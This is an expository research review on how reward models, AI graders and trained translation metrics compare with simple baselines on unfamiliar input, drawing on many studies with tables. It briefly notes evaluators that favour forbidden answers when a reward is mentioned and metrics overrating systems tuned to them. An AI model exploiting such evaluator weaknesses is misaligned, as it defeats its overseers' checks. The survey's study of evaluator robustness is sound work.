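The source of the pairs matters even when their number is fixed. Trained on 800,000 pairs, the same network matched 62.8% of Arena users' choices when the pairs came from Stack Exchange and 55.1% when they came from Reddit. When all the pairs came from Stack Exchange's mathematics board, it matched 62.9%. Training on votes about mathematical answers therefore helped the network predict choices in general chat, either because it had learned something about quality or because Stack Exchange voters and Arena users like the same surface features.

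None of these three studies compares its learning curve with a simple baseline, so they don't show how many pairs a reward model needs to beat a rule such as length on a new domain, or whether more noise changes that number as it does for regression. The length rule's 65.1% agreement with Arena users can't serve as the baseline because it comes from a different and apparently easier sample, on which strong reward models scored about 77%. Liu and colleagues report that earlier open reward models scored 59% to 64% on the Arena sample that Wang and colleagues used.

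### A separate scoring layer or the model's own probabilities

How a model turns its internal state into a score also affects what it learns. The reward models discussed so far are *explicit*: they have an extra layer that produces the score. An *implicit* reward model has no such layer. It comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model first. The score of a response y to a prompt x is

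r = β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more likely.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate on new cases from their training sources. In five out-of-distribution settings, implicit models lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explained much of the difference and found an important exception.

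Their explanation concerns what a single training step changes. In an explicit model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final internal state h. If only those weights change, a step on one pair changes the score of any other response in proportion to

h · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

A response's score rises if its internal state is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Pretrained networks tend to give similar states to texts with similar meanings, so the score of a paraphrase of a good answer rises too.

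In an implicit model, the change also depends on the exact words. Suppose every response is one word long and training changes only the weights that turn internal states into word probabilities. The model learns that "yes" beats "no". But the relative probability of "sure" and "nope", which were not in the training data, doesn't change, and the model's accuracy on that pair stays at 50%. With longer responses, training can even lower the score of a paraphrase, because it makes one wording more likely at the expense of others.

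The researchers confirmed this with responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Both kinds of model learned the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, explicit models were still right every time, while implicit models were right about 2% of the time. The next table shows average accuracy across six language models in more realistic tests.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
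|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models do better than implicit ones when the wording changes, but not necessarily when the subject changes. After training on chat, the implicit models were 10 points more accurate than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not settle why. The 2024 study may have found a consistent advantage for explicit models because it tested chat, web answers and summaries but not mathematics or code.

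The separate layer also does not guarantee robustness. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit models' scores by almost 9 points, and after training on mathematics they did no better than guessing on chat and code. Training on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board transferred to chat much better, possibly because forum voters also reward clear and relevant answers, whereas the explicit models' mathematics data taught them only to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

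## How reward models and AI graders score unfamiliar input

Reward models trained on mathematics failed on chat and code, but a simple rule might have failed there too. Few studies report a rule's accuracy on the same cases. In the experiments described here, the evaluator is fixed and nobody trains a policy to raise its scores.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues also measured the *calibration error* of their summary-scoring model, which had lost accuracy on translated text. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its choices and the share of those choices that are right. It was 14.5% on the English originals, 10.8% with translated articles and 20.0% with translated summaries. On unfamiliar summaries, the model made more mistakes and its confidence was a less reliable sign of whether it was right.

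To vary the size of the shift, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of the summaries' words at random. Accuracy fell faster than confidence when they changed a moderate share of the words, but when they changed a large share, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. An evaluator may therefore be most misleading on input that is only somewhat unfamiliar. Translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words.

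Even completely random articles reduced the model's accuracy less than the researchers expected. A model that checked each summary against its article should do badly without that article, so this one probably judged mostly by the summary alone, as a length rule does. The researchers did not test a length rule, but it would probably have lost little accuracy after translation, because the longer of two English summaries is usually still longer in French.

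### Choosing the more predictable answer

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) includes a rule that uses no preference data. The rule picks whichever of two answers has the lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is not simple in every sense, because calculating perplexity requires a large language model. But it is a good control, because the study's reward models started from the same network, LLaMA-30B, and differed from the rule in what they had learned from examples of good and bad answers.

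The researchers built 69 distribution shifts of two kinds. *Extreme* shifts change the subject, difficulty, language or format. For example, a reward model trained to judge Python code was tested on answers about US history, where it reached 84% accuracy. *Probing* shifts test whether a reward model has learned to judge if an answer follows the instruction, or only to prefer a feature that such answers usually have. In one probing shift, the prompt forbids a certain kind of answer but mentions a $100 reward for giving it, and reward models often preferred the forbidden answer.

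The study's main measure is each method's lead over the perplexity rule:

Lead = (S − Z) / T

S is the method's accuracy on the new task and Z is the rule's. The lead is expressed as a share of T, the best accuracy the researchers could get from the network by training it on the new task itself. If S is 70%, Z is 60% and T is 95%, the lead is 10.5%. The table also gives each method's accuracy when its training and test data came from the same source.

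| Method | Accuracy, matching data | Lead, extreme shifts | Lead, probing shifts | Lead, 15 hardest shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 94% | +7% | +9% | +4% |
| Prompt tuning | 84% | −6% | +9% | −1% |
| Mass mean shift | 86% | +7% | +14% | +12% |
| Random guessing | 50% | −24% | +8% | −1% |

On extreme shifts, the perplexity rule did far better than guessing, and fine-tuning did only slightly better than the rule. Prompt tuning, which trains a short artificial prefix and leaves the network unchanged, did worse than the rule. A rule without fitted weights therefore outperformed a learned evaluator here, but the result depended on which method was used to train the evaluator.

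On the probing shifts, fine-tuning beat the perplexity rule by 9%, but random guessing beat the rule by 8%. The rule did worse than chance because the researchers designed many of these cases so that the wrong answer was the more predictable one. Fine-tuning's lead over the rule therefore means little, since fine-tuning was hardly better than guessing.

*Mass mean shift* is the least flexible of the three training methods. It averages the network's internal states for good answers and for bad ones, then scores a new answer by how far it lies in the direction from the bad average to the good one. When the test data matched the training data, it was 8 points less accurate than fine-tuning, but on the 15 hardest shifts it led by more than that. This resembles the results for heuristics and regression, where the method that fitted its training data best did not predict best. The comparison on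 the hardest shifts is somewhat unfair because the researchers selected shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly. On the extreme shifts, the two methods tied.

Across all the shifts, the fine-tuned reward model agreed with the perplexity rule more often (70% of the time) than it chose the right answer (66%). The researchers suggest that fine-tuning picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, and that these features tend to make an answer predictable. There is little evidence that the model learned from its training data to use predictability as a cue. If it had, it should have copied the rule's mistakes most closely where the rule had worked best in training, but the correlation was only 0.2.

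Larger LLaMA models did better on the extreme shifts but not on the probing shifts, and their mistakes overlapped more with the perplexity rule's. These results are from 2023. Later reward models with carefully curated training data have done much better on pairs where the worse answer has the more appealing style, but that test does not include the perplexity rule.

### Process reward models and models that think aloud

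*Majority voting* is a simple heuristic for math problems that needs no training. A developer samples many solutions to a problem and keeps the most common final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared it with two reward models on 224 questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams newer than the models' pretraining data. Each method chose an answer from 100 solutions to each question. The process reward model, which scores every step, beat both majority voting and the outcome reward model. The distribution shift was modest because the questions were new but similar in kind to familiar ones.

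Changing the model that writes the solutions can matter more than changing the questions. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained reward models on solutions from a fairly weak generator and used them to choose among solutions from stronger ones. It reports that outcome reward models became unstable on this unfamiliar output. With OpenMath2, one of the stronger generators, choosing solutions with any of the study's three reward models still gave higher accuracy than the 66.2% from a single answer.

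*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested a bigger change in input. Reasoning models write long passages before they answer, in which they try an approach, express doubt about it and check it again. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a well-known process reward model, to guide three reasoning models and four standard mathematical models. At each step, the generating model wrote five possible continuations, and the one the reward model scored highest was kept.

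The table shows accuracy with a single unguided answer and then with guidance.

| Generating model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard models* | | | |
| QwenMath2.5-7B | 30% → 36% | 66% → 69% | 24% → 25% |
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 25% | 40% → 55% | 11% → 16% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 22% | 43% → 52% | 10% → 15% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 19% | 36% → 48% | 11% → 20% |
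| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24% → 42% | 54% → 49% | 15% → 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% → 48% | 74% → 73% | 34% → 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% → 46% | 72% → 70% | 15% → 14% |

Guidance from the reward model improved all 12 results for the standard models but lowered eight of the nine for the reasoning models. The unguided answer is a simple baseline, although the paper does not present it as one. Choosing one of the five continuations at random gives the same distribution of solutions as writing only one, so in those eight cases the reward model's choices were slightly worse than random choices.

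Guidance lowered the reasoning models' scores by only about 2 points on average across eight of the nine results. The ninth, DeepSeek-R1-Llama on OlympiadBench, rose by 17.5 points, and the paper does not explain why. With that result included, the reasoning models average 42.9% both with and without guidance, so it is safer to conclude that guidance did not help them on average than that it harmed them.

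Reasoning models also left less room for improvement. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of the MATH500 problems with one answer and 75% when any of four answers could count, so its answers to a given problem were rarely a mix of right and wrong. For Mathstral-7B, the figures were 40% and 58%. Even a perfect evaluator might therefore have helped Qwen3-8B less than Mathstral-7B, but that cannot explain the declines.

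Dontsov and colleagues argue that the reward model scores reasoning text by its surface features. They used linear regression to predict the model's score from its internal state at each layer. For standard solutions, prediction was almost impossible in the early layers and improved gradually. For reasoning text, the second layer already explained over 60% of the variation in scores, before the network could have done much analysis of the mathematics. They also found 50 internal features that were more active on reasoning text. Forty of these responded to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar formatting, and only ten to mathematical content.

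This second piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers searched for features that distinguish reasoning text from standard solutions, and the two obviously differ in formatting. They did not change the formatting or switch off the features to see whether the scores changed. They also tested only one process reward model and had no access to its full training data.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, independently found that search guided by process reward models did not consistently beat methods without one on long reasoning. They attribute this to step quality, which either peaks and then declines or declines from the start. Their fix uses the reward model's own scores to detect the peak and stop the search there. On this account, the scores still contain useful information, and part of the problem is how developers use them.

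### Agent runs and an untrained encoder

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, provide one of the few direct comparisons between a trained evaluator and the same evaluator without its training. Their scorer, Precog-RM, predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. It works as follows:

- A large pretrained text encoder turns each of the agent's actions, and each response from its environment, into a list of 3,072 numbers.
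- A small network turns the whole sequence into a single point.
- The developer supplies a few successful and failed attempts at the same task, normally four of each, and averages the points in each group.
- A new attempt gets a higher score the closer it is to the average success and the further it is from the average failure.

If the distances to the two averages are d₁ for success and d₀ for failure, the predicted probability of success is

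P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(d₁ − d₀))

Training changes only the small network. The control is identical except that this network has random weights. A random network still tends to map similar inputs to nearby outputs, so it preserves much of the information the text encoder captured.

The researchers used runs from three agents on three benchmarks, which cover customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. They report AUROC, the probability that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The next table averages their results over the three benchmarks, using only tasks that were not in the training data.

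| What is new, apart from the task | Trained scorer | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.865 | 0.771 |
| The agent, after training on one other agent | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| The agent, after training on two other agents | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| The benchmark, after training on one other benchmark | 0.720 | 0.771 |
| The benchmark, after training on two other benchmarks | 0.734 | 0.771 |

The trained scorer still outperformed the untrained network when scoring a new agent, and training on a second agent more than doubled its lead. Both training agents attempted the same tasks, so the gain came from the variety of agents, not from extra tasks. On a new benchmark, the trained scorer did worse than the untrained network in all nine combinations of training and test data that the study tried, and adding a second unrelated benchmark to the training data helped little.

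The random-weight control shows that training on other domains hurt performance on the unfamiliar tasks. Without that control, the trained score of 0.72 would have looked like a moderate decline and a reasonable result. Gill and colleagues conclude that such training overwrites useful structure that random weights leave intact.

A smaller experiment, with only one training run per setting, supports this explanation. The researchers trained the network on customer service for different numbers of practice rounds, then tested it on new customer service tasks and on the other two benchmarks.

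| Practice rounds | Customer service | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.826 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| 4,000 | 0.906 | 0.687 |
| 8,000 | 0.891 | 0.661 |

Most of the benefit on familiar tasks came in the first 800 rounds, while performance on other tasks kept falling. A developer who looked only at customer service results would have no reason to stop at 800 rounds.

The untrained network is not a simple rule like counting words, because it depends on a large pretrained encoder and eight labelled runs of the new task. Those runs also give it fresh information about the task, as last week's official figure did for the flu heuristic. Its better performance is evidence against fitting an evaluator to the wrong domain, but it doesn't count against learned representations, which the network itself uses.

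A still simpler method averages the encoded steps of each run and checks whether the result is more similar to the average successful run or the average failed run. With the same number of labelled runs, it scored about 0.78 across the three benchmarks, again higher than the scorer trained on other benchmarks.

When the training data did include the benchmark, the trained scorer clearly beat this averaging method, by about 0.10 with one labelled success and one labelled failure to learn from, and by 0.06 with eight of each. Training on related tasks thus gave it a good prior, which mattered less as task-specific data accumulated. A single scorer trained on all three benchmarks did almost as well as three specialised ones, so covering the target domain did not require giving up the others.

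### One reward model, three data sets

An informal audit of ArmoRM, a reward model with eight billion weights, shows that such conclusions can depend heavily on the test data. ArmoRM produces 19 scores with labels such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "readability", and combines them into one. The audit checked how often each of the 19 was higher for the response that people preferred. On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a data set of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, only readability passed the audit's threshold of 65%. The helpfulness score was right 43% of the time, worse than guessing. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 scores passed, and on pairs from HelpSteer2 the audit counted 18 as valid.

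The difference between HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2 is smaller than it looks from these counts. Several scores that failed on HH-RLHF were right about 60% of the time, which is better than chance on 800 pairs, and some that the audit accepted on HelpSteer2 were right less than 65% of the time. Label quality also differs. If 39% of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong, as estimated earlier, and the errors are random, even a perfect evaluator would match only 61% of them.

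Readability was the best of the 19 scores on HH-RLHF, where it was right 71% of the time, but it was right only 47% of the time on HelpSteer2. A rule based on the best single cue from the first data set would therefore have failed on the second. The verbosity score rose from 39% to 58%, which means the preference on length reversed between the two data sets.

### Essays on questions the scorer has not seen

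Automated essay scoring is a good place to compare learned evaluators with simple features, because researchers scored essays with such features long before they used language models. The natural distribution shift to test is a new essay question. A scorer trained on essays about school uniforms may have learned which words appear in good essays on that topic, which doesn't help it score essays about television.

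Hand-made features avoid this problem because they do not depend on the question. *Activations as Features* (2025) explains that this is why they are common in scoring essays on new questions. It also says their main weakness is that most are statistics about words and sentences and cannot represent the logic or quality of an argument.

The usual measure is *quadratic weighted kappa*, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. A rule that gives every essay the same mark scores 0, so any score on this measure is already a comparison with the simplest possible rule.

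In *Factors Influence Cross-Prompt Scoring of Arabic Essays*, Suleiman and Goweder (2026) found that BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, only matched a feature-based baseline, at 0.621. The baseline beat two more elaborate types of model in four of six configurations. In early runs, a more complex model had appeared to win by 0.637 to 0.556, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled how the software split the text and how they chose which version of each model to test.

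The small-sample argument predicts this kind of result, since data for Arabic essay scoring are scarce. But the feature baseline beat small or specialised networks, not the large language models that people now use as graders. Such a baseline is also only relatively simple, because it fits weights to many features.

Large models fine-tuned on essays lose accuracy on new questions. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) trained an open-weight model on essays answering two questions from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model's agreement with human markers was 0.828 on other essays from the same source as its training data and 0.702 on essays answering eight new questions. The paper notes that an earlier study reported 0.81 for fine-tuned models but trained and tested them on those eight questions. This report counts that earlier result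 as out of sample but not out of distribution.

General models can grade essays without training on marked examples. *Context is Enough* (2025) gave a language model the essay and the marking criteria, and the model reached 0.49 on one collection of essays and 0.36 on another. On both, it did better than a single cue, how predictable the essay's text is given its topic. This cue is close to the perplexity rule that rivalled reward models in 2023, so that rule's success does not carry over to every kind of judgement. The marking criteria may explain the difference, since they specify what to look for and the cue does not use them.

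These studies used different essays and marking scales, so their levels of agreement are not directly comparable. The gap between 0.621 and 0.49 therefore does not establish that features beat prompted graders. A fair test would run both on the same essays, along with a plain word count.

Choosing methods by their test results can still bias the comparison. *Activations as Features* trained simple linear scorers on the internal states of language models, but it used the test data to pick the best-performing part of each network, as the paper acknowledges. This makes the result too favourable, as would using the test data to pick the best of 168 one-feature rules.

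Some newer systems combine the two approaches. A language model turns the marking criteria into specific features and rates each essay on them, then an ordinary regression converts the ratings into a mark. *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits* (Li and Ng, 2026) examines another way to adapt, *transductive learning*, in which the scorer uses the new essays before anyone has marked them. This suits a classroom, where a teacher has the whole set of essays at once.

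### Prompted graders and graders trained for one task

Outside essay scoring, papers often report an AI grader's accuracy alone, which can be hard to interpret. If 95% of the answers in a test are correct, a rule that approves every answer is 95% accurate. The basic form of Cohen's kappa removes this advantage:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the rule that always approves, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so κ is 0. *PRBench* (2025) used κ to compare graders with human experts on difficult professional questions. For 101 tasks, two experts and several language models judged whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion on a list. κ was 0.59 between the experts, 0.60 between the experts and both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 0.54 between the experts and Claude Haiku 4.5.

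The better graders therefore agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did, and far better than any constant verdict would. Kappa does not rule out every simple alternative, because a rule based on length could also score above 0. But a length rule would give a response the same verdict on every criterion, so it is poorly suited to this kind of detailed grading.

A grader can also have high average accuracy but do poorly on difficult cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), graders with a basic prompt were right on 96.6% of all items in one classification task but only 61.8% of the ambiguous ones. Ambiguous items were about 8% of the total but 88% of the errors. A long prompt with examples raised accuracy on the ambiguous items to 66.3% but lowered it from 98.1% to 93.6% on a clearer group, so overall accuracy fell slightly. If a new domain has a larger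 share of ambiguous cases, a grader's average accuracy will drop even if it judges each type of case as well as before.

Graders' agreement with people also varies widely by task and model, according to the Judge-Bench benchmark, cited in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025). Response length is one cause. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested whether graders could tell if the supplied documents supported a response's claims, and every grader it examined did worse as responses got longer. Its system picks graders for each response, and for the longest ones it nearly always included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which remained the most accurate. A simple cue such as length can therefore help a developer choose between learned evaluators, even where it would be a poor evaluator itself.

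A small grader fine-tuned for a particular task can outperform a much larger general one. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to rate a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5, based on video. The models, with four and eight billion weights, ranked first and fourth among 22 on a benchmark of 2,831 episodes, ahead of far larger general models. No model did well on every type of task.

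The main source of training data, Open X-Embodiment, contains mostly successful attempts, so a grader could do well on it by always giving a high rating. To prevent this, the researchers created failures from successful videos by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it short. They measured error as the average distance from the correct rating. If all five ratings were equally common, always giving a 3 would produce an error of 1.2, so a useful grader's error has to be considerably lower.

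The benchmark's videos came from the same collections as the training videos, which gave the fine-tuned models an advantage over the general ones. The TOEFL study is a harder test of specialised training because its eight test questions were new. The essay scorer's agreement with human markers fell on these questions, but not severely. The safety-trained reward model in *ENCORE* did much worse on harmless requests that sounded dangerous, where it was far less accurate than a general model of the same size prompted as a judge. The new essay questions called for the same skill as the old ones, but the harmless requests called for the opposite verdict from most of the safety model's training data.

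## Translation metrics as a direct test of trained scores against string matching

Research on machine translation directly compares trained scores with string matching, which the essay studies do not. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest in which people rate the output of many translation systems. Researchers then check how well string-overlap metrics, trained metrics and AI graders agree with the human ratings of the same translations.

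### From shared letters to fitted ratings

chrF compares a translation with a reference as BLEU does, but by runs of one to six characters instead of runs of words, which gives partial credit for different forms of a word. "Translated" and "translates" don't match as words, but they share six of their seven four-letter sequences. chrF combines precision P, the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation:

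chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

The score gives recall more weight than precision. It is 0.54 when precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.5, and 0.71 when the two values are swapped, so leaving material out lowers the score more than adding extra material does.

COMET, a trained metric, starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a network pretrained on text in many languages. The network turns the source text, the translation and the reference into three lists of numbers. A small added network takes these lists, along with combinations of them, and outputs a score. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

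(score − human rating)²

Zouhar and colleagues describe two stages of training, first on overall scores that people gave to translations, then on ratings from experts who marked individual errors and their severity. In the usual scheme, a minor error subtracts one point and a major one subtracts five. Ratings varied so much between annotators that training was very unstable until the researchers put each annotator's ratings on a common scale.

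### Biomedical text in 2024

In 2022, WMT's organisers recommended trained metrics and described them as robust to changes of domain. Zouhar and colleagues suspected that some of this success came from a good match between training and test data, because WMT often uses the same domains, such as news, year after year. They collected about 25,000 expert judgements of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs and calculated each metric's lead over string matching:

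Lead = τ(metric) − average τ(BLEU, chrF, TER)

TER, another string metric, counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

The comparison depends on two assumptions: that string metrics work equally well in every domain, because nobody has tuned them to any, and that a given difference in τ means the same improvement in every domain. The first is doubtful. Medical terms, for example, often have a single accepted translation, which would make matching more reliable. String metrics did agree with experts more closely on biomedical text than on WMT's usual texts, while trained metrics agreed less closely, and both changes reduced the trained metrics' lead.

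BERTScore helps separate the effect of the pretrained network from the effect of training on human ratings, because it uses the same network as COMET but no ratings. Its lead over string matching did not shrink the way COMET's did. When the researchers improved the underlying network with more text from the domain, BERTScore got better and COMET did not. COMET's weakness therefore came from its training on ratings.

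COMET was weaker on biomedical text at every stage of training on WMT ratings, but more training did not make it sharply worse there, whereas the agent scorer's results on other benchmarks kept falling. Adding 1,000 biomedical judgements raised COMET's correlation with experts from 0.287 to 0.313, and using 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first 1,000 brought over 60% of the gain. Even without these judgements, COMET was the most accurate metric on biomedical text. The study covers only one new domain, and its translations came from systems entered in a 2021 contest.

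### String matching overtakes trained metrics at WMT25

The next large-scale contest to test this had a different result. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compared 48 automatic scorers on 16 language pairs. The organisers used a program to select source texts that were hard to translate, most of them about a paragraph long. Each language pair had translations from around 20 systems, and 14 pairs had references by professional translators.

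The contest measured accuracy at two levels. At *segment level*, a metric is correct if it ranks two translations of the same passage as the human annotator did, including ties. At *system level*, it is correct if it ranks two translation systems overall as people did, with partial credit that depends on how certain each ranking is.

The table gives average results for the 14 language pairs with references, and for the 12 of those pairs that don't include Egyptian Arabic or Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal.

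| Metric | How it scores | Segment, 14 pairs | Segment, 12 pairs | System, 14 pairs | System, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.789 | 0.779 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 0.543 | 0.528 | 0.770 | 0.755 |
| YiSi-1 | Pretrained network, no ratings | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.791 | 0.782 |
| BERTScore | Pretrained network, no ratings | 0.553 | 0.534 | 0.770 | 0.754 |
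| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.709 | 0.712 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained on ratings | 0.539 | 0.551 | 0.727 | 0.768 |
| TASER-Ref | Prompted o3, with reference | 0.549 | 0.550 | 0.846 | 0.862 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, no reference | 0.489 | 0.479 | 0.849 | 0.854 |

At the segment level, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were the top three metrics, ahead of every trained metric and AI grader. Only chrF is strictly simple, because YiSi-1 and BERTScore rely on large pretrained networks. YiSi-1 uses the same network as COMET-22 for most of the languages, so its higher score is further evidence that fitting to ratings can reduce accuracy on new material.

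At segment level, chrF beat COMET-22 and MetricX-25-Ref by only 1.5 percentage points, and MetricX-25-Ref did better than chrF in 8 of the 14 language pairs. At system level, chrF led the two trained metrics by 6 to 8 points, but it was clearly worse than GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The organisers called the segment-level result surprising and did not fully explain it. They suggested that harder and longer texts, fewer passages per language and a wider range of languages may have contributed. They also repeated the system-level analysis with the measure used in earlier contests, and the results changed little.

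Another of their tests explains much of the system-level gap. Developers sometimes train a translation system to score well on metrics such as COMET, which then overrate its output. When the organisers kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. chrF's lead therefore fell from 0.080 to 0.016. Developers can also train on string metrics such as BLEU, but few developers of modern systems are likely to do so.

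### Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri

chrF's segment-level lead over MetricX-25-Ref depends on two languages. Without Egyptian Arabic and Bhojpuri, MetricX-25-Ref is ahead by about 1 point. A second set of human ratings, available for 12 pairs with references, shows the same pattern. chrF leads by 1.7 points over all 12 and trails by 1.5 without the two languages.

In Egyptian Arabic, chrF scored 0.625 and MetricX-25-Ref scored 0.370. The organisers treat small differences in a metric's scores as ties, using the cut-off that gives the metric its best result. For MetricX-25-Ref, no cut-off did noticeably better than calling every pair a tie, which would have scored about 0.37 because the annotator gave both translations the same rating in about 37% of the Arabic comparisons.

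Many translation systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and some produced a mixture of languages for Bhojpuri. A translation in the right language or dialect shares more characters with the reference, which probably helped chrF. Trained metrics build on multilingual networks, which tend to represent the same meaning in similar ways across languages, so the wrong dialect may hardly affect their scores.

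Here a simple rule outperformed a trained evaluator on unfamiliar input, but the evidence comes from only two languages, and the translations had a particular fault that string overlap is well suited to penalise.

chrF was much less useful for identifying very bad translations in a mixed collection. The organisers tested whether a score below some cut-off could flag translations that people had given fewer than 10 points out of 100. The table shows F1, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of bad translations that were flagged. Serbian is included because some systems had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic.

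| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| MetricX-25-Ref | 79% | 47% | 51% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |

The Arabic figures look high for every scorer because so many of the translations were bad that flagging all of them would have scored about 76%. In Bhojpuri and Serbian, chrF did worse than both learned scorers. One likely reason is that good translations vary more for some passages than for others, so a chrF score of 40 might be good for one passage and poor for another. This doesn't matter at segment level, where the comparison is only between translations of the same passage.

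### Round numbers and ties

The AI graders' poor segment-level results are partly due to how the measure handles ties. The organisers asked the general models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and a model that gives many translations the same round number will tie pairs that people rated differently. The scoring procedure can turn small differences into ties but cannot break existing ties. Claude 4 scored only 0.352 at segment level but 0.833 at system level, where averaging over many passages makes ties unimportant. Its system-level score would also have been poor if it had usually put translations in the wrong order.

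A control metric called sentinel-cand supports this explanation. It takes only the translation as input, so it cannot check the meaning against the source or the reference. It scored 0.494 at segment level, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489, but 0.572 at system level, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.849.

AI graders did much better in a study that used a different measure. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) collected native speakers' ratings of 160 translations in each of five languages. The table shows how strongly each scorer's results correlated with those ratings. Correlation does not count a tie as an error.

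| Language | Gemini 3 Flash as grader | XCOMET-XL, trained | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, beat the trained metric only in Indonesian. The AI grader beat both in every language, without a reference. The comparison favours the grader somewhat, because it and the human annotators saw instructions about the translation's audience and tone, while the other two metrics did not. The correlations also cover translations of different passages, which is the kind of comparison that seems to suit chrF least.

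### How much string matching owes to the reference

At WMT25, chrF compared each translation with a professional reference translation, while GPT-4.1 and the other general models could compare it only with the source text. Giving o3 the reference raised its segment-level score from 0.499 to 0.549, which closed most of its gap to chrF. Part of chrF's advantage over AI graders therefore came from having the reference. On the 12 language pairs that remain when Arabic and Bhojpuri are excluded, o3 with a reference beat chrF at both the segment and system levels.

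String metrics could not be used for the two language pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai. Most trained metrics also failed on Maasai at segment level, scoring 0.489, about what calling every pair a tie would score. Claude 4 reached 0.555 but did no better than the others against a second annotator's ratings.

References also vary in quality. Human raters gave the reference sole first place in five language pairs but ranked it in the middle in three others. The table compares average system-level results in the two groups.

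| Metric | Strong references | Weaker references |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.851 | 0.699 |
| COMET-22 | 0.703 | 0.661 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | 0.657 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1, no reference | 0.868 | 0.838 |

chrF lost 15 points with weaker references and fell behind MetricX-25-Ref. Egyptian Arabic is in the strong group and pulls down MetricX-25-Ref's average there, but the order of the two metrics reverses even without it. The groups also differ in their languages, so reference quality may not be the only cause.

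Weak references may be becoming more common, at least relative to the translations they are used to judge. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined expert ratings of the references in earlier WMT contests. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Experts marked errors in 19% to 87% of the reference passages, depending on the language pair.

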